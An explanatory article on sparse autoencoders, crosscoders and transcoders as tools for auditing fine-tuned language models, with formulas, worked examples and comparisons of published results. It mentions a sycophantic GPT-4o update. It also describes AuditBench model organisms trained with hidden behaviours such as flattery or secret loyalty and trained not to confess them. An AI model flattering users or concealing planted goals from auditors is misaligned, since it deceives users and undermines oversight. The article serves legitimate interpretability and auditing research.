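# Crosscoders, transcoders and per-layer sparse autoencoders for auditing fine-tuned language models

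## What an auditor looks for in a fine-tuned model, and how sparse dictionaries help

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are tools for examining the inside of a language model. Each is a *sparse dictionary*, a long list of directions in the model's internal activity. Only a few directions are active on any one piece of text, and many match something a person can name. Researchers first built these dictionaries to study one model at a time, but since 2024 they have also used them to compare a model before and after *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning is further training that can turn a general text predictor into an assistant or give it a speciality, and it sometimes leaves the model with unintended habits.

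An auditor making this comparison has both versions of the model and wants to know what changed, without knowing which behaviour to test for. Ordinary testing is poorly suited to this because someone must first think of the situation in which the new behaviour appears. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as a search for contexts that may be rare or unforeseen, in a model that may have several changes at once, some harmless and some not. Inspecting the model's internals might have caught a change like the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that update looked good in offline evaluations because none of them tracked sycophancy.

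*Model diffing* means finding what changed inside a model by comparing it with an earlier version or with another model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, liken it to software review, where a programmer reads only the changed lines, and trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The argument for diffing a fine-tuned model is that fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, therefore expect its effects to be limited in scope and easier to understand than the whole model. They note, however, that nobody has yet shown conclusively that fine-tuning mostly repurposes abilities the model already had.

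### What there is to compare

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector of numbers for each token, the *activation*. Every layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*:

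h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The activation at layer ℓ is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks so far have added, so information written early can stay in the residual stream for many layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but normally does not change its architecture, so the original and fine-tuned models produce activation vectors of the same size at the same layer. An auditor can subtract one vector from the other, which gives a few thousand unlabeled numbers per token. Examining them one by one does not help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

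The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, with the directions only nearly perpendicular. Each number in the activation vector then helps represent many concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this is still a hypothesis for large models. Neurons with mixed meanings can arise even when there are enough neurons for every concept, and dictionary methods can return readable features even without superposition, so a readable feature is weaker evidence about the model than it appears to be.

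### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions from the activations of one layer. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, most of them zero:

f = σ(W x + b)

Here W and b are learned numbers, and σ is a function that removes negative values and, in some designs, small ones as well. The decoder then adds up the active features, each with its own direction dᵢ, to give a rebuilt activation (plus a constant vector, left out here):

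x̂ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The dictionary is much larger than the vector it describes. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 numbers, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, used 16,384 features. Nobody tells the SAE what the features should be. Training only adjusts the encoder and decoder, over a large body of text, to make a loss small. In the form that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give, the loss for one activation is

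‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared size of the *reconstruction error*, x − x̂. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Each feature's penalty also includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction. Without this factor, training could halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

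A toy case shows the parts at work. Let the activation be x = (3.4, 3.7, 1), and let the dictionary hold five directions of length one:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0, 0, 1)
- d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- d₅ = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the encoder activates feature 3 with strength 1 and feature 4 with strength 5. The decoder returns 1 × d₃ + 5 × d₄ = (3, 4, 1). The error is (0.4, −0.3, 0), with a squared size of 0.25, and no other strengths for these two features would make the error smaller. If λ is 0.2, the sparsity penalty is 0.2 × (1 + 5) = 1.2 and the total loss is 0.25 + 1.2 = 1.45. A person who reads only the features will miss whatever the model had stored in the direction of the error.

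Using a third feature would remove the error, because 0.625 × d₁ + 1 × d₃ + 4.625 × d₄ equals x exactly. Every SAE involves this tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of active features, and designs differ mainly in how they balance the two.

### L1, TopK and BatchTopK

The loss above uses an *L1 penalty*, which grows with the sum of the feature strengths. Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but a count provides no gradient for training, so they use the sum as an imperfect substitute. In the toy case, the third feature raises the penalty by only 0.05 (from 1.2 to 1.25) and removes 0.25 of error, so the L1 loss is lower with three features than with two.

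The L1 penalty also causes *shrinkage*. With the same two features and the same λ, the loss is lowest at strengths of 4.9 and 0.9, not 5 and 1, because reducing the strengths slightly lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. A feature whose proper strength was below 0.1 would go to zero, even though the concept was present. This distortion is modest for a single model, but in a dictionary shared by two models it can make a concept seem absent from one of them, which an auditor would read as a change.

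A *TopK* SAE drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features in advance and no penalty shrinks the strengths that remain. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, so a comma gets as many as a word with a complex meaning.

*BatchTopK* keeps the n × k largest strengths across a batch of n tokens, so the number of active features can vary between tokens. With k = 2 and four tokens, it keeps eight strengths, and one token may have five of them while the others have one each. In the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. At an average of 32 active features per token, BatchTopK also reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK did. After training, a feature's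 activity on one text should not depend on which other texts are in the batch, so they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold. They estimate it by averaging the smallest strength kept in each of a number of batches. JumpReLU, another common design, learns a separate threshold for each feature during training. It did about as well in their comparison, but reaching a chosen level of sparsity with it takes trial and error.

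### Scoring a dictionary

Two numbers describe the trade between sparsity and accuracy. *L0* is the average number of features active on a token. The *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reproduces:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that always returned the average would score 0.

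An auditor can't judge a dictionary by FVE or L0 alone. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes principal component analysis as a baseline. This method re-expresses each activation along perpendicular axes. It reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions, so it simplifies nothing. Even when both values are good, an auditor who picks a dictionary by FVE may pick the wrong one. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generated artificial activations from known features and tested which SAEs recovered those features. The design with the highest FVE, based on matching pursuit, recovered them poorly, while Matryoshka SAEs had the best features but poor FVE.

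Another check is to replace the model's activations with the rebuilt ones as it runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses this to define *loss recovered*, which is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for replacing the activations with zeros. Other researchers compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the replacement, using *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

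### From a feature to a meaning

Training a dictionary produces directions, called features, that have numbers but no names. To interpret a feature, a researcher collects the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they share. Dictionaries now contain thousands or millions of features, so a language model usually reads the passages and writes the label. The label is a guess based on correlation, because it describes the texts on which the feature is active, and the audited model may not use the feature when processing them.

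*Steering* tests the guess about what a feature represents. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, or subtracts it, while the model runs, and watches the output. Barez and colleagues set out three questions for such tests: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the behaviour (sufficiency), and whether the effect matches the label without changing unrelated behaviour (specificity). A feature can be sufficient but not necessary, for instance when the model represents the same concept in several places.

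Sparse dictionaries have two known defects that matter for audits. The first is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" does. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. The second defect is instability. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur, and that rare and context-specific features vary most. An auditor is likely to care about these less stable features.

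### Sharing across layers and across models

Because SAE training is unstable, an auditor can't simply train one SAE on each version of the model and compare the two lists of features. Many features would differ by chance. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) notes that separately learned dictionaries do not allow a direct comparison of features across checkpoints of a model in training. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) points out that a dictionary for the fine-tuned model alone offers no baseline for telling an anomaly from an ordinary feature. The comparison therefore needs something shared by both models.

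The word "crosscoder" covers both sharing features across layers and sharing them across models, which are separate choices. A *cross-layer crosscoder* uses one set of features for several layers of one model, so a concept that persists through ten layers can appear once instead of ten times. A *two-model crosscoder* uses one set of features for two models, with a separate decoder direction for each, and usually covers only one layer. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model at the middle layer, and Minder and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. A crosscoder can also share features across both layers and models, as in one that Lindsey and colleagues trained on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, but this is rare in audits.

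| Method | Layers | Models | What the dictionary rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAEs | one per dictionary | one | that layer's activations |
| Cross-layer crosscoder | several | one | the activations of all those layers |
| Transcoder | one | one | an MLP block's output, from its input |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | reads one, writes to it and all later ones | one | MLP outputs |
| Original model's SAE, reused | one | two, in turn | each model's activations, with the same features |
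| SAE fine-tuned in stages | one | two, in sequence | the activations of the model at each stage |
| Two-model crosscoder, with or without reserved features | usually one | two | both models' activations |
| Crosscoder over layers and models | several | two or more | all of these activations at once |
| Difference SAE (diff-SAE) | one | two, subtracted | fine-tuned minus original activations |
| Transcoder adapter | one per adapter | two | the change in what an MLP block computes |

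### What a successful audit would show

Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a real model should find, so researchers score audit methods on *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares the approach to studies in mice, where scientists recreate a disease in the laboratory to understand it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection built for auditing, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained further not to confess it.

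An audit must first find the changed behaviour. In *AuditBench*, an AI investigator questions the model with a given set of tools and ends with ten guesses, and a classifier counts the run as a success if any of them matches the planted behaviour. This is a fair measure of detection, but it does not penalise wrong guesses. In a real audit, each false alarm takes up the auditor's time, and a method that flags thousands of features will probably include the right one just because it flags so many. Kocher and colleagues come closer to counting false alarms by measuring what share of the words a method returns relates to the fine-tuning. They then test whether an auditing agent does better with those words than without them.

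The finding must also explain the behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. The fine-tuned model may not use this feature, and the original might still be steerable towards confessing even though its dictionary lacks the feature. Steering both models along the feature's direction can help test both possibilities, but steering strong enough to change the output may affect several features at once, or may produce the behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own.

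## One dictionary for all layers compared with one dictionary per layer

An auditor who does not know which layers fine-tuning changed could train an SAE at every layer and read them all, but much of the reading would be repetitive because many concepts persist from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model in which two concepts are already present at layer L. The MLP blocks of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into a third concept, and all three remain at layer L+4. Over these five layers, per-layer SAEs need five features for each of the first two concepts and three for the third, or 13 in total. Most of the causal links between these features only connect a concept at one layer to the same concept at the next. An ideal crosscoder would have three features, with one link from each of the first two to the third.

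A model may also build a concept in several layers at once. Neighbouring blocks add their outputs to the same running total, so two of them can work almost in parallel, each supplying part of the concept. Lindsey and colleagues call this *cross-layer superposition*. A dictionary that covers both layers could represent the concept as one feature.

### How a cross-layer crosscoder works

For each token, the crosscoder takes the activations x(ℓ) at every layer it covers. Each layer has its own encoder matrix W(ℓ), and the crosscoder adds up the results from all layers before setting negative values to zero (the function called ReLU):

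f = ReLU(Σℓ W(ℓ) x(ℓ) + b)

Each feature therefore has one strength, fᵢ, for the whole stack of layers. Weak signs of a concept at several layers can add up and activate its feature, even if no single layer would have been enough. To rebuild the activations, the crosscoder has a separate decoder direction dᵢ(ℓ) for each feature at each layer (again leaving out a constant vector):

x̂(ℓ) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(ℓ)

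A feature's direction can differ between layers in both angle and length. If the length is near zero at a layer, the feature contributes almost nothing there. The lengths are fixed after training, so a feature whose direction has length 2 at layer 5 and length 1 at layer 6 contributes twice as much at layer 5 on every token where it is active.

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers and penalizes each active feature by the summed lengths of its directions:

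Σℓ ‖x(ℓ) − x̂(ℓ)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σℓ ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖

The same equations describe a two-model crosscoder if the sums run over models instead of layers.

Penalizing the sum of the lengths of a feature's directions makes the crosscoder's loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. Suppose a feature has directions of length 1 at four layers. The sum is 4, which equals the combined penalty of four separate SAEs for the same concept. Treating the directions as one long vector and penalizing its length, the joint L2 norm, would give √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. The crosscoder would then have a lower loss merely because it spreads features over layers.

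The sum also does more to keep features out of layers where they hardly matter. If a feature has length 1 at one layer, adding a length of 0.1 at a second layer raises the sum by 0.1 but the joint norm by only about 0.005. Lindsey and colleagues found that the joint norm gives a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of active features across the whole model. However, they recommend it only when layer-specific features and comparisons with SAE losses are unimportant, and auditors usually need layer-specific features. Crosscoders that use TopK or BatchTopK often have no such penalty, in which case nothing in the loss discourages features from spreading across layers.

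### Acausal, weakly causal and strictly causal versions

The crosscoder above is *acausal*, because its features read from all the layers that they help reconstruct. A feature's contribution at layer 3 may depend on what the model computed at layer 15, although information in the model flows only from earlier layers to later ones. This is fine for describing the activations compactly, but it makes it harder to explain how one concept leads to another. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) contrasts this type with causal crosscoders, which predict later layers from earlier ones.

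In a *weakly causal* crosscoder, each feature reads from a single layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. In a *strictly causal* crosscoder, each feature predicts only activations computed after the ones it reads. The best-known example is the cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of MLP blocks. Lindsey and colleagues note that strictly causal crosscoders cannot capture what attention blocks compute, because attention brings in information from other tokens.

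### The first comparison, on an 18-layer model

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared the crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally, and they presented the results as preliminary.

The comparison depends on how much computation each approach takes. A crosscoder feature here has 18 encoder vectors and 18 decoder directions, while an SAE feature has one of each. Training a crosscoder with F features therefore takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with F features each. If F is 10,000, the same amount of computation can train 10,000 crosscoder features or 180,000 SAE features. If the layers had nothing in common, the crosscoder would need all 180,000 features to do as well, which would take 18 times as much computation.

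The layers had a lot in common. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than the per-layer SAEs. This shared structure made up for most of the crosscoder's eighteenfold disadvantage, but at large budgets it still needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the crosscoder described the whole model with far fewer active features than the 18 SAEs combined, at the same reconstruction error. Some of this reduction comes from the counting method, since a concept that persists through all 18 layers counts 18 times for the SAEs and once for the crosscoder. But it still leaves fewer features for a person to read. In principle, a researcher could get the same reduction by training SAEs and then grouping features that activate on the same text, but random variation between SAE training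 runs makes that difficult.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at how features were spread over the layers. Most features had their longest decoder direction at one layer and shorter ones before and after it. The decline was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many features had decoder directions of substantial length at most or all layers. This spread fits cross-layer superposition, but it also fits a model that builds a concept at one layer and only amplifies it at the next.

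Feature directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still changed considerably, even between layers where the feature remained strong. Earlier work had treated a feature as the same across layers if its direction stayed the same. A crosscoder instead groups directions that are active on the same text, so it can follow a concept whose direction changes. MLP blocks may be one cause of these changes. In a smaller experiment, the crosscoder took the residual stream before an MLP block as input and reconstructed both that stream and the block's output. Many features appeared in both places, but their two directions were only weakly related, so MLP blocks may pass on many concepts unchanged except for their direction.

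Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder whose features each cover only a few neighbouring layers does about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same computation, even though most features peak at one layer. They tried windows of K layers, from K = 1, which amounts to per-layer SAEs, to K = 18, the full crosscoder. The loss changed almost linearly between these extremes, so no window size gave most of the benefit for a fraction of the computation. This is partly because some features cover two or three layers and others nearly all 18, so each layer added to the window helps some of them.

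To reach the same loss, weakly causal crosscoders needed slightly less computation than acausal crosscoders and slightly more than per-layer SAEs. But they needed three to four times as many features as acausal crosscoders. Lindsey and colleagues expected that more efficient code, which skips inactive features, might let weakly causal crosscoders use less computation than per-layer SAEs.

### Gemma Scope 2

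The largest public set of cross-layer crosscoders is part of Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) released the collection in December 2025 and listed auditing and debugging AI agents among its intended uses. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection also has crosscoders for all five models, but each crosscoder covers only four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. The crosscoders have between 64,000 and a million features, with a target of 50 or 150 active features per token.

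These crosscoders are weakly causal, so every feature needs a decoder direction at its own layer and at each later one. With the same number of features starting at each layer, a full-depth version for an 18-layer model would need 171 blocks of decoder weights (18 + 17 + … + 1), compared with 18 for per-layer SAEs. A four-layer version needs only ten. McDougall and colleagues used code that skips inactive features, so computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The number of weights still grew with the square, and they had to split the decoders across many devices.

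They also saved time by initializing each crosscoder from trained single-layer SAEs. Simply joining the SAEs produced duplicates again, with several features for roughly the same concept at different layers. They therefore went through the SAEs from the earliest layer onwards, and each time they chose a feature, they excluded the later-layer features whose encoder directions aligned best with its decoder direction. The decoder directions moved during training but stayed fairly close to their starting points. Single-layer features were thus good approximations of the crosscoder's final features, which suggests that per-layer SAEs already find many of the same features and mainly lack the links between layers.

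The four-layer design limits how precisely an auditor can locate a concept with a crosscoder. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the crosscoder covers layers 16, 31, 40 and 53, so an auditor might learn that a concept arose between layers 31 and 40, but not at which layer. It is also unclear how well the crosscoders perform, because McDougall and colleagues did not compare them with SAEs in their published evaluations. They list matching features across neighbouring layers as an open problem.

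### Tests against per-layer SAEs in 2026

*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas et al., 2026) compared acausal crosscoders with per-layer SAEs on eight middle layers of four small models. The crosscoders reconstructed activations less accurately on all four models. On Gemma 2 2B, their mean squared error was 3.29, against 1.58 for the SAEs. The paper also included a probing test, which picks the one feature that best detects a labelled property of a text, such as its language or topic. The test's F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the feature misses cases or gives false alarms.

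| Model | Per-layer SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorized crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 |

The standard crosscoder did much worse than the SAEs on three of the four models. Part of the reason may be that all the dictionaries activated 64 features per token on average, but the crosscoder's 64 had to describe eight layers, while each SAE's 64 described one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the factorized crosscoders in the last column also used 64 features for all eight layers and beat the SAEs on every model. A standard crosscoder has a separate set of numbers for a feature's direction at each layer. The factorized version builds these directions from a shared set of components, so what it learns at one layer also affects the others.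 Demou and colleagues trained each version only once per model, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, got a more favourable result for standard crosscoders. They trained several kinds of dictionary on eight models, with five random starting points each, and measured how far the model's predictions shifted when rebuilt activations replaced the real ones. On Gemma 2 2B, this shift, measured as KL divergence, was 0.057 for the crosscoder, 0.076 for TopK SAEs and 0.083 for plain SAEs. The order was the same on the other seven models. Crosscoder features also steered the sentiment of generated text more effectively than plain SAE features when the steering strengths were set to change the model's predictions by the same amount.

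The two results are compatible, because a rebuilt activation can be further from the original and still preserve more of what matters for the prediction. An acausal crosscoder may also have an advantage in the KL test, because it can use later layers, where the model is closer to its final answer, to rebuild earlier ones. SAEs trained one layer at a time, but with the model's output as the target, preserved predictions better than sharing features across layers did. Their KL divergence was 0.046 on Gemma 2 2B, but they took about six times as long to train as plain SAEs.

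Kaneko and colleagues also tested a stricter form of sharing, in which all layers had the same encoder and only the decoders differed. It had the highest KL divergence of all the methods on every model. One would expect this if concepts change direction from layer to layer, since a single encoder cannot adjust to those changes. Their proposed method keeps a separate dictionary for each layer and trains its features to predict the features active at the next layer. In GPT-2 Large, they could follow a feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17. They also found that a feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. A crosscoder cannot directly show such a split, because each of its features has one strength for all layers.

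Many of a crosscoder's features can also go unused. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained a crosscoder on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, and compared it with a TopK SAE at layer 11. GPT-4o rated their features about equally easy to interpret, at 4.16 and 4.15 out of 5. But only 8.8% of the crosscoder's 16,384 features, about 1,400, were active on the evaluation text, compared with 97.0% of the SAE's. Training choices probably account for part of the difference, since only 29.0% of features were active in an SAE with a plain ReLU encoder.

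### Where a crosscoder feature gets its information

Decoder lengths seem to show an auditor where in the model a concept is present. Demou and colleagues tested this by setting one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input and measuring how much each feature's strength changed. They repeated this for every layer, then divided each feature's total change by its largest change from any one layer. The result, which they call *functional coherence*, ranges from 1, if a feature depends on one layer alone, to 8, if it depends equally on all eight. For example, if removing layer 5 changes a feature's strength by 80% and removing any of the other seven changes it by 10%, the score is (0.8 + 7 × 0.1) / 0.8, or about 1.9.

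For standard crosscoders on Pythia-410M, the average was about 2, while the same calculation with decoder lengths gave more than 7. An auditor relying on decoder lengths would conclude that a typical feature spanned all eight layers, when its activity depended mostly on one or two.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn cross-layer features, and they note that features with low scores tended to detect surface patterns such as digits or closing brackets. Using a language model as a judge, they found that only 128 to 405 of the 16,384 features in each standard crosscoder had a clear meaning, though they warn that such judgments are not always reliable. To raise the scores, they trained factorized crosscoders with randomly chosen layers hidden from the encoder. Functional coherence doubled, and the number of meaningful features rose to between 1,195 and 3,319.

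But reading from few layers is not in itself a defect, because one layer may be enough to detect a concept that persists in the residual stream. Every feature of a weakly causal crosscoder reads from one layer by design. The highest probing scores also came from factorized crosscoders trained without hidden layers, whose functional coherence was still about 2. Auditors can use decoder lengths to see which layers a feature helps rebuild, but they need a test like this one to see which layers activate it.

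Sharing one dictionary across layers does not solve the instability of SAE training either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an extreme case in which crosscoders reconstructed two copies of the same layer-12 activation from Pythia-1.4B. Crosscoders trained from different random starting points shared only 2% to 3% of their top 50 features. The cause was one direction along which the activations vary far more than along any other. Handling that direction outside the dictionary raised the overlap to over 90%, while doing the same with a random direction made almost no difference. An auditor who relies on a crosscoder feature should therefore check that it reappears in a second training run.

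### What an auditor gains and risks

The main gain from using one dictionary for all layers is a shorter list of features to read, but it also makes causes easier to trace. If a feature at layer 10 is active because of a concept that the model formed at layer 1, an auditor using per-layer SAEs has to follow the concept through a chain of nearly identical features. With a weakly causal crosscoder, the auditor can go directly back to the feature at layer 1, which helps in finding where a new behaviour begins.

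That shortcut is also a risk. The crosscoder's layer-1 feature writes straight to layer 10, but in the model the concept has to pass through the layers between, and any of them may amplify it, redirect it or make it depend on something else. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the crosscoder's causal account "likely differs from that of the underlying model". If fine-tuning changed layer 6 so that it passed on a concept only in certain contexts, the direct link from layer 1 to layer 10 could hide that change. To test such a link, an auditor has to intervene in the model itself, at the layers the crosscoder skips.

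A crosscoder may also miss a change confined to one layer. Suppose there is room for only one more active feature on a token. A feature for a concept that runs through 18 layers might remove 1 unit of squared error at each, or 18 in total, while a feature for a new concept at a single layer removes 4. A TopK crosscoder would reduce its total error more by using the first feature. An SAE trained on that single layer would do better with the second, which removes 4 units there instead of 1. The penalty on summed decoder lengths reduces this bias because it is larger for features that span many layers.

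Fixed decoder lengths cause a similar problem. If the original model always carried a concept from layer 8 to layer 12, and the fine-tuned model sometimes suppresses it between those layers, one feature cannot represent both cases. The difference has to go into another feature or into the reconstruction error.

None of the 2026 comparisons measured how often this happens, because none compared a model before and after fine-tuning. Researchers have used an all-layer crosscoder to track fine-tuning in a very small model trained on children's stories, but that is very different from auditing a large model. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for the same four layers as each crosscoder, so an auditor can use the crosscoder to find concepts that persist across layers, then check the single-layer SAEs for anything it missed.

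## Transcoders: describing what a layer computes

SAEs and crosscoders reconstruct activations, so they can show an auditor that a concept is present at some layer, but not how the model computed it. If a fine-tuned model has an active feature for flattery at layer 20, the auditor will also want to know which earlier features activated it. Much of that computation happens in the MLP blocks. A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary that approximates one of these blocks by predicting its output from its input.

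Let x be the vector that enters an MLP block and y the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. An SAE trained on the block's output computes its feature strengths from y and uses them to rebuild y (leaving out a constant vector, as before):

f = σ(W y + b), ŷ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ

A plain transcoder has the same target but computes the strengths from x:

f = σ(W x + b), ŷ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training reduces ‖y − ŷ‖² in both cases. The transcoder's task is harder because it never receives y. Each of its features has to pair a pattern in the block's input with the direction that the block writes in response.

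This pairing makes it easier to trace causes through a model, which was the main purpose of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). With an SAE on either side of an MLP block, the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else in the input, because the block is nonlinear. With transcoders, an earlier feature s contributes a simple amount to the input of a later feature t through the residual stream:

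fₛ × (wₜ · dₛ)

Here wₜ is the row of the encoder W that belongs to feature t. The product in brackets is fixed after training. If it is 0.4 and feature s has strength 5, then s adds 2 to the input of t.

Claims about transcoders also need stronger evidence than claims about SAEs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes the change from SAEs to transcoders as a move from modelling representation to modelling computation. An SAE with readable features and a small error is a valid description of what an activation contains, even if the model never computes with those features. A transcoder with equally readable features and an equally small error can still be wrong about the computation, because it may produce the right output by a different method from the model's.

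### Skip and cross-layer transcoders

With 32 active features, a plain transcoder can only respond to its input along 32 directions at a time, while a real MLP block responds along many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a learned matrix S that carries the input straight to the output:

ŷ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + S x

A *skip transcoder* includes a matrix that models the roughly linear part of a block's behaviour, so the features can describe the rest.

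A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) covers all the MLP blocks of a model at once. Each feature reads the input of one block and helps predict the output of that block and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as follows, with k running from the first layer to layer ℓ:

f(ℓ) = σ(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ Σᵢ fᵢ(k) dᵢ(k→ℓ)

The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and this sparsity penalty:

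λ Σℓ Σᵢ tanh(c fᵢ(ℓ) ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖)

The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty approximates the number of active features. The length ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ is the joint norm of all the feature's decoder directions, not the sum of their lengths, and critics of CLTs have focused on this choice. Like a weakly causal crosscoder, a CLT needs far more decoder weights than a set of single-layer dictionaries. The alternative with fewer weights is to train *per-layer transcoders*, one for each MLP block.

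### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then built a *replacement model* by substituting the CLT's predictions for the MLP outputs. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original half the time. They tested it on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. The two models disagree partly because each layer passes a slightly wrong input to the next, and these errors build up.

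To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for a single prompt. They reuse the attention patterns and normalization values from the original model's run on that prompt, and add the reconstruction error, y − ŷ, at every layer and token. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the CLT is accurate, because the added errors correct for whatever the CLT missed.

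An *attribution graph* is a map of this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens, and each link shows how much one node adds to another. In one example, the model completes the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, a path runs from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for saying that word's first letter, and the three paths meet at a feature for saying "DAG". A full graph can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues remove those that matter least. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

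Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. According to a 2025 review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, they reproduced many of the original findings.

### Error nodes

An *error node* represents everything the dictionary failed to predict at one layer and token. It can influence later nodes, but nothing leads into it, so an auditor who traces a behaviour back to an error node cannot trace it any further.

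Two scores measure how often this happens. The *completeness score* is based on the fraction of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. A feature that receives 6 units of input from an earlier feature, 1 from a token and 3 from an error node has a completeness of 0.7. The graph's score is the average over all nodes, weighted by their influence on the output. The *replacement score* is stricter because it counts only the influence that travels from the prompt to the output without any contribution from an error node. If features and tokens supply 90% of the input at each step, a chain of four steps keeps only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the influence.

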